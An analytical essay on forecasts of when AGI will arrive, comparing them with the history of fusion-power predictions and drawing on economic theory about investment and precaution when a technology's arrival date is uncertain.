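Ord argues that everyone should hold a broad distribution, because equally well-informed people disagree and a narrow range assumes that most of them are wrong. This argument is persuasive for a minister who cannot judge the technical dispute, but weaker for a specialist with reason to think one side has better evidence. A range of 3 to 100 years is also very hard to prove wrong, since it covers arrival at almost any time this century.

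### The revisions of autumn 2026

Several forecasters moved their dates sharply in November 2026 after METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration.

Kokotajlo's group reacted most strongly. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Kokotajlo's earlier forecast gave only a 28 per cent chance of reaching a similar threshold, with a deadline one year later.

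The METR report was the biggest reason for the change. Lifland and colleagues calculate that it implies AI is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given a speedup that large less than a 4 per cent chance of happening by November. They are not sure why the model was wrong. Because it failed within three months, it is a weak guide to the next ten years, and its replacement depends heavily on one uncertain estimate about one company.

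Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, had put the chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028 at 50 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. On 25 November 2026 he raised it to over 50 per cent, with a provisional figure of 65, as Digg reports in *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). Minimal AGI can do the cognitive tasks that most people typically do. Full AGI, which Legg expects three to six years later, covers the whole range of human thought, including developing new scientific theories.

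Demis Hassabis expects AGI within two to three years, as Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*. He defines AGI as human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities, and proposes to test for it by asking whether a system that knows only what people knew in 1911 could derive general relativity. This definition is close to Legg's full AGI, which would come in the early 2030s by Legg's estimate of the gap between his AGI milestones. Hassabis therefore expects this level of AGI sooner than Legg does, although Legg's headline date is earlier.

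Forecasts from outside the companies' management still vary widely. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, sees a one-in-three chance of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year if development does not slow, according to Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026). In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Kokotajlo puts the chance that AI will improve so quickly that it surpasses every human expert before 2029 at above 50 per cent. Ege Erdil, a more sceptical researcher, puts it at about 20 per cent, and his median forecast for full automation is 2040. Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There’s No Time* (2026) collects further revised forecasts, including Dwarkesh Patel's new expectation of superintelligence by 2030, and notes that many sceptics remain.

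### How well have AI forecasters done?

Nobody has a track record of forecasting AGI itself. Sarma and colleagues cite Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala's analysis of 95 older forecasts of AI timelines, which found expert predictions "indistinguishable from non-expert predictions and past failed predictions". Forecasters in this small dataset tended to place AGI 15 to 25 years ahead, regardless of when they made the forecast.

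The later surveys look different, with the predicted wait for machines that outperform people at every task falling from 45 years in the 2016 survey to 24 in the 2023 survey. Some of the suspicion remains, because 24 years is within the old range.

Recent forecasts on narrower questions have mostly underestimated how fast AI would progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results. The general public and superforecasters, who have excellent records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress most. AI experts did better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd also underestimated progress, forecasting that AI systems would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. They had reached 94 per cent by September.

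The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In 2023, respondents to a survey by Grace and colleagues gave AI a 50 per cent chance of solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, within 27 years. Todd reports that by December 2024 the median forecast in a similar survey was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of the prize problems, and Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) reports that AI agents found it in 88 hours.

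These misses may not be independent. Progress sped up after 2024, and Todd's forecasts were often halfway between the faster trend and the older one. If other forecasters hedged in the same way, the same mistake made many forecasts wrong. Eighteen months of fast progress do not prove that forecasts for 2040 are also too late. Most forecasters also correctly expected no large effects on output or employment by now.

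### Which signals are robust?

Sarma and colleagues, writing in April 2026, rated the signals that people commonly use to judge AI timelines.

| Signal | Robustness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in computing power for training | High | Computing power may not be sufficient |
| Capital investment | High | Markets can be irrational |
| Movement of forecasts towards earlier dates | High | Definitions vary and participants are unrepresentative |
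| Continued gains from larger models and more data | Medium | The pattern may break |
| Specific arrival dates | Low | No track record, and results depend heavily on assumptions |
| Economic effects | Low | Disciplines disagree, and nobody knows how fast AI will spread |

The ratings describe how consistent and independent each signal is, not how accurately it predicts a date. Even so, "high" seems generous for two of them. Forecasts from surveys, platforms and models have all moved earlier, but they respond to the same events, and Sarma and colleagues themselves warn that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives. Agreement among these forecasts is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among independent ones.

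Investment is similarly hard to interpret as evidence of when advanced AI will arrive. Large technology firms spend more than $300 billion a year on AI infrastructure, far more than in any earlier AI boom. But the firms that spend the most also tend to announce the earliest dates, so an official who takes the spending as confirmation of their forecasts may be counting the same opinion twice. Some firms may also be spending mainly because they fear that a rival will build advanced AI first.

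Forecasts can also change what happens. Moore's Law began as an observation about progress in computer chips. The industry then planned around it, and Gordon Moore himself called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", since any firm that didn't keep pace would fall behind. Forecasts that AGI will arrive soon may likewise attract money and talent, while forecasts of a later arrival may discourage investment or preparation.

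A forecast can also prompt action that stops it from coming true. Lifland and colleagues assume no deliberate slowdown, and they use their forecast to argue for a pause. If governments agreed to one, 2027 could pass without a superhuman AI researcher, and nobody could tell from the missed date whether the forecast had been sound. ERDA's date of 1998 for a fusion plant can't be judged either, because the condition it depended on was never met.

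### What a policymaker can use

The shift in forecasts towards earlier dates is well supported. A department that last set its assumptions in 2020, when the Metaculus median was about 2070, should update them. It should not assume that forecasts will keep moving earlier, because forecasters who knew that next year's estimate would be earlier should already have changed this year's. Individual forecasters also reverse course. Kokotajlo moved his estimate from about 2027 to about 2030 in late 2025, then back towards 2027 a year later.

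The wide range of forecasts is useful because both camps accept much of it. Before the November revision, Kokotajlo gave a one-in-ten chance to a date after roughly 2050. Erdil, who expects a much longer wait, gives about a one-in-five chance to a date before 2029. A government that rules out early or late arrival is more confident than the leading advocates on both sides have been.

Short-range indicators are useful because people can soon check whether they read them correctly. Sarma and colleagues suggest watching how much AI research is automated, how systems perform on reasoning tests that are hard to pass by memorising answers, and whether productivity rises across the economy. These measures need constant upkeep. For example, a test on which the best system scores 94 per cent can no longer show much improvement.

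People's impressions of how much AI helps them are also unreliable. In a METR trial with early-2025 tools, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them 20 per cent faster when it had made them 19 per cent slower. AI companies hold the best data on automated AI research, and outsiders have to estimate what the companies don't disclose. METR would not have been surprised if Anthropic's true rate of progress were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times its historical rate, so even the present speed of AI development is uncertain by more than a factor of two.

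## Does fusion's record tell us anything about AI?

People who doubt that AGI will arrive soon often compare it with fusion. Chambers (2026), in *Perpetually 5 to 10 Years Away*, expects AGI to be "like nuclear fusion, perpetually 5 to 10 years away". World of Weird Things' *how do you build the everything machine?* (2025) makes the same comparison, and describes the eventual arrival of AGI as "a matter of faith" since the early 2000s. Their argument has two premises:

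- Fusion experts said for decades that a power plant was within reach, and their dates passed without one.
- AI experts now make the same kind of forecast about AGI.

Fusion has missed its forecast dates, although the American forecasts assumed budgets that Congress never provided. This suggests that AGI will miss its dates too only if AI forecasts are of the same kind, which is open to doubt.

Even if fusion's record can't help predict when AGI will arrive, the comparison can support other conclusions. *5 Years Away*, a blog post, warns that inflated promises distort government policy and investment. If fusion always seems close, people may see little reason to spend heavily on the renewable power they can already buy. Hype about AGI could do similar damage whether AGI arrives in 2028 or 2080. Fusion's budgets may also show what happens to a long programme when its backers lose interest,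 and ITER may show how rival countries can run one together.

### "Always thirty years away" as evidence

If an event has a constant hazard rate, a good forecaster should keep reporting the same wait until it happens, even though this looks like bad forecasting. A radioactive atom with a half-life of 30 years that has already survived a century still has a median wait of 30 years before it decays. Physicists know its hazard rate, so they learn nothing from its survival.

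Fusion planners cannot defend their forecasts by assuming a constant hazard rate. With a median wait of 30 years, that assumption implies an 11 per cent chance of arrival within five years, yet in 1976 even ERDA's crash programme would have needed about 14 years to produce a fusion plant. Each machine in ERDA's series that worked should also have shortened the remaining wait, which a constant hazard rate leaves unchanged.

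Peter Turchi, who has spent 60 years around plasma physics, remembers a different pattern, in which the predicted wait for a reactor grew with the age of the research programmes. The wait was 10 years when the programmes were 10 years old, and 20 years when they were 20 years old. In *Fusion power's future*, Turchi (2022) calls this a problem in which "the only time scale is the elapsed time".

A simple formula produces this pattern. Suppose the chance that a programme is still waiting at age *t* falls as 1/*t*, so that it halves whenever the age doubles. A programme that has reached age *t* then has an even chance of finishing before age 2*t*. Its median remaining wait is therefore *t*:

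chance of waiting *m* more years = *t* / (*t* + *m*), which is one half when *m* = *t*

The hazard rate, or the chance per year that the wait ends, is roughly 1/*t* for a programme of age *t*, which is about 2 per cent at age 50. The average wait is infinite, because a few programmes go on practically for ever. For the average remaining wait to equal the programme's age, the chance of still waiting has to fall faster, as 1/*t*². This follows from a derivation in *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024), a paper on the idea that the longer a technology has lasted, the longer it will last.

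The hazard rate can fall like this even if the technology gets no harder, because the forecaster may be learning how hard it always was. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) starts from a rule that Laplace proposed for events with a constant but unknown chance. Each year without success makes a high chance less believable, and after *n* such years the estimate for the next year is 1/(*n* + 2). Davidson counts 64 failed years from 1956, when AI research began, which gives an estimate of 1/66. The median remaining wait is then 65 years, so Laplace's rule reproduces Turchi's pattern almost exactly.

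Davidson rejects Laplace's rule for AGI because it implies a 50 per cent chance of success in the first year of research, which is absurd for an ambitious project. Davidson prefers a first-year chance of about 1 in 300, based on other technologies that scientists set out to build and on how long mathematical conjectures stay open. Sixty-four years without success then lower the yearly chance only to 1 in 364. Someone who always expected AGI to be difficult should therefore learn little from the fact that nobody has built it yet.

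The result also depends on what counts as an attempt. Davidson's central estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 was 4 per cent when attempts were counted in calendar years, 8 per cent in researcher-years, and 15 per cent in computing power. These figures are now of historical interest, since they deliberately left out evidence about what AI systems could do. But the choice of unit matters for fusion too. If attempts are measured in money, the years of low funding after 1985 count for much less than their number suggests.

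### Which pattern fits the forecasts?

According to *How long is the fuse on fusion?* (Dylla, 2012), the United States had paid for fusion research for 45 years when TFTR closed in 1997, which puts the start at about 1952. The table compares the programme's age with the waits forecast in official plans and publications. Except for the official plans of 1990, the forecasts from 1989 onwards come from the collection by Takeda and colleagues, excluding entries that only repeat the joke.

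| Year of forecast | Age of programme | Years to a demonstration plant | Years to a commercial plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1976 | 24 | 22 | – |
| 1980 | 28 | 20 | – |
| 1989 | 37 | – | 25 to 40 |
| 1990 | 38 | 30 to 35 | – |
| 1992 | 40 | – | 40 to 50 |
| 1998 | 46 | – | at least 50 |
| 2016 | 64 | 20 | 10 to 25 or more |
| 2022 | 70 | 8 to 20 | 8 to 28 |

Until the late 1990s, forecast waits grew roughly in line with the programme's age, as Turchi remembers, especially for commercial plants. Since then they have shrunk as the programme has aged. At age 70, Turchi's pattern would give a median wait of 70 years, but every forecast in the last row is under 35 years. For demonstration plants, a steady wait of about 20 to 30 years fits the whole period better than one that grows with the programme's age.

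Neither fit can establish how the hazard rate behaves, because that would take many completed cases, and fusion is a single wait that has not ended. Biologists have such cases for species. *Modelling the longevity of complex living systems* (2024) describes how to plot the share of species that survive to each age. A constant hazard gives a straight line when only the vertical axis is logarithmic, and a power law such as 1/*t* gives a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. Even-toed hoofed mammals fit the constant hazard.

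People can also take opposite lessons from the same record. Rafelski and Steinmetz (2026), in *Science of Nuclear Fusion*, plot fusion forecasts from 1986 to 2025, fit straight lines to them, and infer that a conventional magnetic reactor will not be available in the foreseeable future. They favour other approaches, such as powerful short-pulse lasers, and would be surprised if no reactor unrelated to ITER were running before 2039. They hold fusion's bad record against only the conventional reactors, although the newer approaches have even less of a record to judge.

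AI forecasts have recently moved in a way that fits neither pattern. The Metaculus median for AGI was about 50 years away in 2020 and about seven years away in early 2026. Under a constant hazard it would have stayed at 50 years, and under Turchi's pattern it would have grown to 56. The fusion joke describes AI forecasts from before about 2016 quite well, because they usually put AGI 15 to 25 years ahead whatever the year. The forecasters who have since moved their dates may all be making the same mistake, but it would be a different one from the mistake fusion forecasters made.

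According to Turchi, people used to make the same joke about electric rocket propulsion, that it was 30 years away and always would be, but hundreds of spacecraft now use it.

### Where the two fields differ

A fusion machine that gets two-thirds of the way to break-even produces nothing its developers can sell, whereas AI companies earn large revenues from systems that fall well short of AGI. *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* puts revenue growth in 2025 at 200 to 300 per cent for OpenAI and about 800 per cent for Anthropic, which then tripled its revenue in a single quarter of 2026. Fusion research has had useful by-products, and Dylla credits it with vacuum technology that chipmakers needed. But for most of its history the main work depended on legislators staying interested for decades. AI developers can fund part of the next system with income from the last one. Their sales do not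 show that AGI is near, because customers pay for what the systems do today.

Fusion has also received far less money than AI. Snowden's *Space Sector vs. Fusion Sector* cites an industry count that puts the total raised by fusion companies at $9.7 billion. Large technology firms spend that much on AI infrastructure in less than two weeks. This gap weakens the argument about dates most if Paz-Soldan is right that fusion stagnated because nobody invested enough, since AI has plenty of investment. Fusion's record is more relevant if the physics and engineering were harder than experts thought, because AI researchers could also be underestimating the difficulty of their work.

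Turchi attributes the success of electric propulsion to frequent tests with quick results, and worries that fusion experiments are too large and expensive for this. TFTR took more than six years to get from ERDA's plan to first plasma. Some companies are trying to shorten the cycle. Helion has built seven prototypes, and Snowden reports that it recently added a test machine less than one-eighth the size of the latest prototype. AI developers can learn faster still. The latest delay to ITER's main experiments is four years. At the pace METR measured, the length of task that AI can complete would double almost seven times in that period.

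Fusion looks better understood scientifically than AGI. Dylla describes the science of fusion as well understood, and engineers can calculate what a reactor must achieve. AI developers have no comparable theory of what would be sufficient for AGI. A sceptic can argue that if fusion took this long with known physics, AGI should take longer. But without a theory nobody can rule out an early success either, and since 2023 most forecasters have been surprised by how quickly AI improved. Fusion's remaining unknowns are also larger than "well understood" suggests. Rafelski and Steinmetz calculate that a one-gigawatt plant would burn about 160 kilograms of tritium a year, while the laboratories they list hold less than 100 grams each. The plant would have to make its own tritium, at a rate nobody has demonstrated.

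AI can also speed up its own development, because AI systems help to build later ones. A reader makes this point in a reply to *Racing Towards Fusion and AI*, in which Heninger (2025), who has worked in both fields, compares the two industries. A fusion plant would not help much with building the next one, since engineers can get their electricity anywhere. If the speedup that forecasters estimated in November 2026 grows, the hazard rate should rise with time, the opposite of what Turchi's pattern requires.

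The last difference is what is at stake if the date is wrong. Another reader of Heninger's essay argues that fusion would replace existing power sources and leave most jobs largely unchanged, whereas AGI could change nearly every activity and give a decisive lead to whoever has it first. Heninger replies that the industrial revolution was built on cheap energy, so very cheap fusion could change a lot too. That is possible, but power stations take years to build, so other countries would have time to respond.

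### What the sceptics get right

Fusion researchers once had a trend line as impressive as AI's. When Dylla started work at Princeton in 1975, the laboratory's machines produced about a trillionth of the energy needed to heat the gas. By 1995 that ratio had improved by a factor of 100 billion, doubling roughly every six and a half months. This was slightly faster than the METR trend, although some of the gain came from switching to tritium fuel at the end. Dylla could think of only one other technology that had improved so much, the microprocessor. Progress then stopped, and JET's 1997 record still stands.

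Fusion's record is a reason for caution about forecasts that extend an AI trend to a date. In fusion, the next improvement required a much larger machine, which governments took decades to build. Each generation of AI systems has also needed much more computing power than the last, and if investors stopped paying for the increase, the trend could flatten well short of AGI. One counterargument is that AI's partial results are valuable. A fusion gain of 0.67 is useless to a power company, while an AI system that completes two-thirds of its tasks may be worth buying. This gives AI investors a reason to continue that fusion's backers didn't have.

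The sceptics are also right that a working demonstration is not a deployed technology. Shutaro Takeda, who led the review of fusion forecasts and co-founded a fusion company, said in Gizmodo's *Why Is Fusion Energy Always ’10 Years Away’?* that the largest obstacle is no longer simply plasma physics. A commercial plant needs magnets, materials, tritium, heat extraction, maintenance, regulation and finance to work together, and solving one does not solve the rest. The National Ignition Facility, which has passed a gain of 1, fires its lasers one to three times a day. A laser power station would need about ten shots a second, which is hundreds of thousands of times as many.

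The public may not see this gap. In Takeda's poll of 4,000 people in Japan, 27 per cent expected fusion to first generate electricity within ten years, the most common answer.

Forecasts about AI have also failed. *5 Years Away* notes that companies promised self-driving cars by 2017 and did not deliver them. Hospitals, courts and factories may likewise take years to adopt a system that already does well in tests. The comparison with fusion is therefore most useful for forecasting deployment and economic effects, particularly where AI has to control machines or satisfy a regulator. It is less useful for forecasting when a capability will first exist, because a developer can use a new system in its own research at once.

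### ITER as a model for AI

Several proposals for international cooperation on AI cite ITER, usually together with CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. They have quite different purposes:

- *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) proposes an AI Safety Project, in which leading researchers would have large computing resources and access to companies' models to study how to make AI reliable.
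- *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) discusses a shared computing cluster, which many universities and some countries could not afford alone.
- Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, want a single secure institution to be the only one in the world allowed to develop advanced AI, with a moratorium everywhere else.

ITER shows that rivals can share a technology. Heninger traces this cooperation to 1969, when Soviet scientists invited British colleagues to Moscow to measure the temperature in their T-3 tokamak. It continued through the Cold War, and ITER's members now represent more than half of the world's population. But sharing was easier because no member expected to sell fusion power for decades. AI already earns money and has military uses, so a country or company that shares its methods gives up more.

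Heninger thinks culture matters more than such incentives. Commonwealth Fusion Systems supplies its superconducting tape, the most important new material in the field, to firms that could become its competitors, while AI companies guard their key methods. Heninger thinks the two industries have similar incentives but made different collective choices. The evidence comes mostly from personal contact with fusion researchers, and Heninger concedes that AI companies expect larger rewards from success. Heninger offers a test of the argument by predicting that Commonwealth will still supply, or plan to supply, at least three other fusion start-ups after SPARC exceeds a gain of 5. If Commonwealth has stopped selling by then, incentives were probably the better explanation.

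Cost-sharing is also a weaker reason for a joint AI project than it was for ITER. Snowden puts ITER's cost at no less than $22 billion, which AI firms now spend on infrastructure in about four weeks without a treaty to share the cost. Governments would join an AI project mainly to gain control over the technology, and ITER teaches us almost nothing about how to do that. It has no power to stop anyone else from building a tokamak, and private companies are now trying to overtake it. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* argues that most of the benefit would come from giving the project a monopoly on AGI development and keeping the leading country from becoming a dictatorship, neither of which a fusion experiment needs rules for.

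Opinions differ on whether ITER has been good for fusion. Rafelski and Steinmetz, who work on some of the alternatives to ITER, credit it with sustaining interest in fusion and training people, but say it also tied up so much money and talent that they call it "the primary obstacle" to newer approaches. Snowden likewise argues that it absorbed a generation of public funding that could have supported many smaller experiments. Nobody can observe what those experiments would have found.

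How much this matters for AI depends on the project's purpose. ITER began in 1988 and is scheduled to burn its intended fuel in 2039. A safety project that took 51 years would be useless if AGI arrived in the 2030s. But a government that wanted AGI to arrive slowly might welcome an institution with ITER's pace, provided nobody could bypass it. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) also warns that a joint safety project could spread technology with dangerous uses and give leading companies an excuse to do less safety research themselves.

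The label "CERN for AI" also hides disagreements about what such an organisation would do. The Simon Institute found 14 prominent proposals and three existing projects described this way, according to a discussion of *A CERN for AI is a distraction*. Some would test AI models and others would build them. Wright, in *CERN to CERN for AI mechanism mapping*, fears that the comparison makes people wrongly believe they know how to create such an organisation.

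### Fusion and the space programme

Fusion companies prefer to compare themselves with private rocket firms. Snowden, an engineer who moved to fusion after 14 years in aerospace, thinks both fields moved from government projects to international ones, and then to start-ups with many designs. The most useful lesson is about how governments pay. In 2006 NASA began offering companies fixed sums for reaching milestones in delivering cargo to the space station, and let them design the vehicles. A later programme did the same for crews, and SpaceX delivered its capsule at roughly half the cost of Boeing's. The Department of Energy copied the method for fusion in 2023, but with only $46 million for eight companies.

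Snowden also explains where the comparison fails. NASA had reached orbit and the Moon decades before private rocket firms arrived, so those firms knew the technology worked. No fusion machine has yet produced net electricity. Rocket firms also had customers waiting, whereas a fusion plant will sell the same electricity as competitors that are cheaper and still improving. Even with these advantages, large reductions in launch costs took about 50 years from the start of the space race, and SpaceX is the only consistently profitable launch company.

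Milestone payments would be harder to use for AGI. NASA could see whether the cargo had reached the station, but a government that offered a prize for AGI would first have to settle what counts as AGI. It could more easily pay for narrow results that an independent tester can check, such as a safeguard that withstands a specified set of attacks.

### A test for the analogy

A comparison between fusion and AI is worth using if the answer to each of these questions is yes:

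- Do we know what caused the outcome in fusion?
- Is the same cause present in AI?
- Does the comparison match like with like, for example deployment with deployment?
- Does the claim still hold when other technologies are included, such as electric propulsion, breeder reactors and quantum computers?

Fusion's record does not support the claim that AGI will always be decades away. Fusion's dates slipped partly because its budgets collapsed, whereas AI budgets have grown. Long-awaited technologies also sometimes arrive, as electric propulsion did.

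It is easier to defend the more modest claim that rapid progress can stop when the next step costs more than its backers will pay. That happened to fusion after the 1990s, and the cost of leading AI systems is also rising. Both cases concern capability. An official who accepts this claim should watch whether AI revenues and investment keep up with the cost of the next generation of systems. If revenues and investment fall behind, fusion's history will become more relevant to AI than it is now.

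## How does an unknown arrival date change what is worth doing now?

Since the 1970s, economists have studied decisions that people must make before they know when a new technology will arrive. Fusion was an early example. They have shown how much the spread of possible dates can change the value of a measure, even when the average date stays the same.

### Assets that arrival would make worthless

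Imagine a power plant that earns 10 a year after running costs (in millions of dollars, say), never wears out, and becomes worthless on the day cheap fusion arrives. Call the yearly benefit *v*, the interest rate *r* and the hazard rate λ, and let *V* be what the plant is worth today. Over the next year the owner earns *v* but also expects to lose λ*V*, since there is a chance of λ that the whole value disappears. At a fair price, the owner does exactly as well as someone who puts *V* in the bank and earns interest of *rV*:

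*v* − λ*V* = *rV*, which gives *V* = *v* / (*r* + λ)

In effect, the owner adds the hazard rate, which is the yearly chance that fusion arrives and ends the income, to the interest rate. At 5 per cent interest, an income of 10 a year is worth 200 if there is no chance of fusion arriving. If the chance is one in thirty each year, or 3.3 per cent, the income is worth 120.

Partha Dasgupta and Geoffrey Heal found this rule in 1974 when studying how quickly to use up a resource that a new technology might one day replace. Dasgupta and Stiglitz point out in *Resource Depletion Under Technological Uncertainty* (1981) that Menahem Yaari had already found the same rule for a consumer with an uncertain lifespan and no heirs.

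If the plant costs 125, whether to build it depends on when the owner believes fusion might arrive, even though the average wait is 30 years in every row of this table.

| Belief about arrival | Value of the plant | Value minus cost |
|---|---|---|
| Certain, in year 30 | 155 | +30 |
| Even odds of year 10 or year 50 | 131 | +6 |
| Constant hazard rate of one in thirty | 120 | −5 |
| The same hazard rate, but half the income survives arrival | 160 | +35 |

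An owner who plans for fusion to arrive in year 30 will build the plant, but one who believes in the constant hazard rate will not. The plant's value differs between the two cases because interest makes early income worth more than late income. If fusion arrives in year 10 instead of year 30, the plant's value falls by 77, but if it arrives in year 50, the value rises by only 28. A wider spread of arrival dates around the same average therefore makes the plant worth less. Under the constant hazard rate the spread is very wide, with an even chance that fusion arrives within 21 years.

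Uncertainty about the arrival date raises the value of income that begins at arrival. A right to 10 a year from arrival is worth 45 today if arrival is certain in year 30, and 80 under the constant hazard rate. The same uncertainty makes competing plants less attractive but can make research on the new technology more attractive. Economists have also valued fusion research as an option.

The last row of the table shows how much depends on what arrival does to the asset. Dasgupta and Stiglitz found that adding the full hazard rate is right only if arrival makes the old asset worthless. If it would still be worth *W*, the correct rate is

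*r* + λ(1 − *W*/*V*)

which lies between *r* and *r* + λ. With half its income left, the plant would be worth 100 after arrival and 160 before it, so the rate is 6.25 per cent instead of 8.3. An owner who could redesign the plant to keep half its income, perhaps by selling heat to nearby factories, could afford to pay up to 40 for the change.

### Why no single date will do

Dasgupta and Stiglitz showed that when the invention date of a fuel's replacement is unknown, planners cannot work out how fast to use up the fuel by choosing one date and treating it as certain. Most calculations at the time made the convenient assumption that the date was known.

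In one model, a country has a fixed stock of fuel that costs nothing to extract. At some point, inventors will find a perfect substitute with a known production cost, such as fusion power. If the country knows the date and its stock is modest, it should ration the fuel so that it runs out on the day of the invention. If the date is unknown, the country should always keep some fuel in reserve in case the substitute is late, which it would not do if it planned around any single date.

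To get the correct value of 120 for the power plant from a single date, its owner would have to assume that fusion arrives in year 18. At 10 per cent interest, the date would have to be year 14. So a ministry cannot publish one "planning date" for fusion that suits every investor.

An uncertain arrival date can call for more caution or less. Dasgupta and Stiglitz compared a constant hazard rate with certain arrival at the average date. If a country has a large stock of fuel, uncertainty is a reason to conserve it. Late invention could leave the country short, while early invention would hardly matter because the country would still burn its free fuel first. If the stock is small, uncertainty is usually a reason to use the fuel faster at first, because rationing is painful and may turn out to have been unnecessary.

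Dasgupta and Stiglitz also suggest that the prospect of a substitute may have helped cause England's timber shortage in the sixteenth century, which coal later relieved. People who knew that better methods of mining coal existed or were on the way would have had less reason to preserve the forests. Historians usually say instead that deforestation drove people to coal. Dasgupta and Stiglitz offer their account as a possibility, and warn that their model is a very special one. In particular, because it uses a constant hazard rate, they cannot widen the spread of dates without also changing the average.

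### Protection that takes time to build

Some measures are worth most if they are ready before the technology arrives. For example, a measure might cost 10, take five years to set up, and prevent a loss of 200 that the technology would otherwise cause on arrival. An AI regulator could be such a measure if it works as intended.

In this example, a government can protect the country with a programme that takes five years and costs 10, and arrival without protection causes a loss of 200. If arrival is certain in year 30, the government should start in year 25, and setting aside 2.9 today at 5 per cent interest would cover the cost. If arrival is equally likely in year 10 or year 50, it should start in year 5. If arrival has a constant hazard rate of one in thirty per year, no delay is safe. Starting a year later saves 0.5 in interest but leaves the country unprotected between years 5 and 6.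 The chance of arrival in that year is about 2.8 per cent, which adds 5.6 to the expected loss before discounting. Delay would be worthwhile only if the loss from unprotected arrival were below about 18.

A fuller calculation discounts the future loss and includes the chance that the technology arrives during the year of delay, after which the measure would no longer be worth taking. This raises the break-even loss to about 38, still far below 200.

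The figure of 38 is also the smallest loss that makes the measure worth its cost at all. With a constant hazard rate and nothing new to learn, the government faces the same problem every year until the technology arrives, so a measure worth starting next year is also worth starting today.

Sarma and colleagues warn that comparing a small cost now with a disaster later can, if taken to extremes, justify almost any precautionary spending. One safeguard is to ask how likely the measure is to work. If it has only a one-in-five chance of preventing the loss of 200, it prevents an expected loss of 40 and barely covers its cost. Even a measure that works perfectly has a 15 per cent chance of being ready too late, which is one reason some researchers weight AI work by its influence in early and late scenarios.

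The case for starting now is also weaker if the government expects to learn something useful by waiting. Suppose a one-year study will show whether the danger is real. If the danger is not real, waiting saves the whole 10. If it is real, waiting saves 0.5 in interest but adds 5.6 to the expected loss. Waiting is better if the chance of a false alarm is above about one in three.

Often the government can start work while the study is under way and stop if the study finds no danger. If the first year of work costs only 2 of the 10, the government should wait only if the chance of a false alarm is above about 73 per cent.

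The government can also wait if a warning would leave enough time to put the measure in place before the technology arrives. If a clear sign always comes that early and has a one-in-thirty chance of appearing each year, waiting for it lowers the expected cost of the measure from 10 to 4 in today's money. But starting now is cheaper if the chance of the technology arriving without the sign is more than about one in eight. Plans that switch policy at agreed signals depend on the same comparison.

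Some measures have one part that takes years to set up and another that can be decided quickly. Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments can wait for signs of job losses before expanding support for workers, if disruption unfolds over years. But the systems that deliver this support, such as retraining programmes and benefits that workers can take from job to job, need years of legislative and administrative work. A government could build the systems now and decide on the payments later.

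### The option value of waiting

Economists have a general theory of when to wait for more information before acting. Its starting point is Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), which considers development that permanently destroys a natural environment. A decision-maker who expects to learn more about the value of that environment should develop less of it now, because preserving it keeps the option to develop it later. Claude Henry published a similar result in the same year. According to the OECD's manual on cost-benefit analysis, waiting has this extra value only if there is uncertainty, an irreversible commitment and an opportunity to learn.

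In their 1994 book on investment, Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied the idea to firms. A firm that could build a factory holds something like a financial option, the right but not the obligation to buy. Once it builds, it gives up the option. An ordinary comparison of the factory's value with its cost leaves out this loss.

The power plant shows how large the loss can be. If fusion is equally likely to arrive in year 10 or year 50, building the plant today brings an expected gain of 6. Suppose an experiment will reveal within a year which date is right. A company that waits can build the plant if the date is year 50, for a gain of 55 in today's money, and decide not to build if it is year 10. Its expected gain is 27, even though it loses a year of sales. The company should build today only if the plant costs less than about 84, while an ordinary calculation would justify building at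 any cost up to 131.

*On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) distinguishes two measures of the value of waiting. The first, from Arrow, Fisher and Henry, counts only what the decision-maker gains by learning, given that it waits. In the example, the company expects a gain of 27 if it waits a year and can learn, but only about 2 if it waits and learns nothing, so learning is worth 25. The second measure, from Dixit and Pindyck, also subtracts the loss from postponing. It is the 27 from waiting minus the 6 from building today, or 21. A company deciding whether to wait should use the 21. The 25 is the value of the experiment once the company has decided to wait.

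The whole gain from waiting comes from the experiment. If a company waits for a forecast that will be just as vague next year, it only loses sales, and the same is true of waiting under a constant hazard rate. Someone who recommends waiting should be able to say what the company will learn, by when, and which answer would change its decision.

### Irreversible spending and irreversible harm

Arrow and Fisher's argument favours early protection, while Dixit and Pindyck's favours delay. Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, explains that both can apply to the same policy. A rule that makes power companies install filters imposes costs nobody can recover, which is a reason to learn more first. But if the pollution does permanent damage, every year without the rule adds to it, which is a reason to act sooner. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis leaves out both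 effects, so it can approve a policy too early or too late.

Earlier theory did not settle which effect is stronger. Pindyck reports that Charles Kolstad studied a pollutant that never disperses. If all the costs of cutting emissions could be recovered, faster learning was a reason to pollute less at first. If some could not, faster learning could be a reason to pollute either more or less at first.

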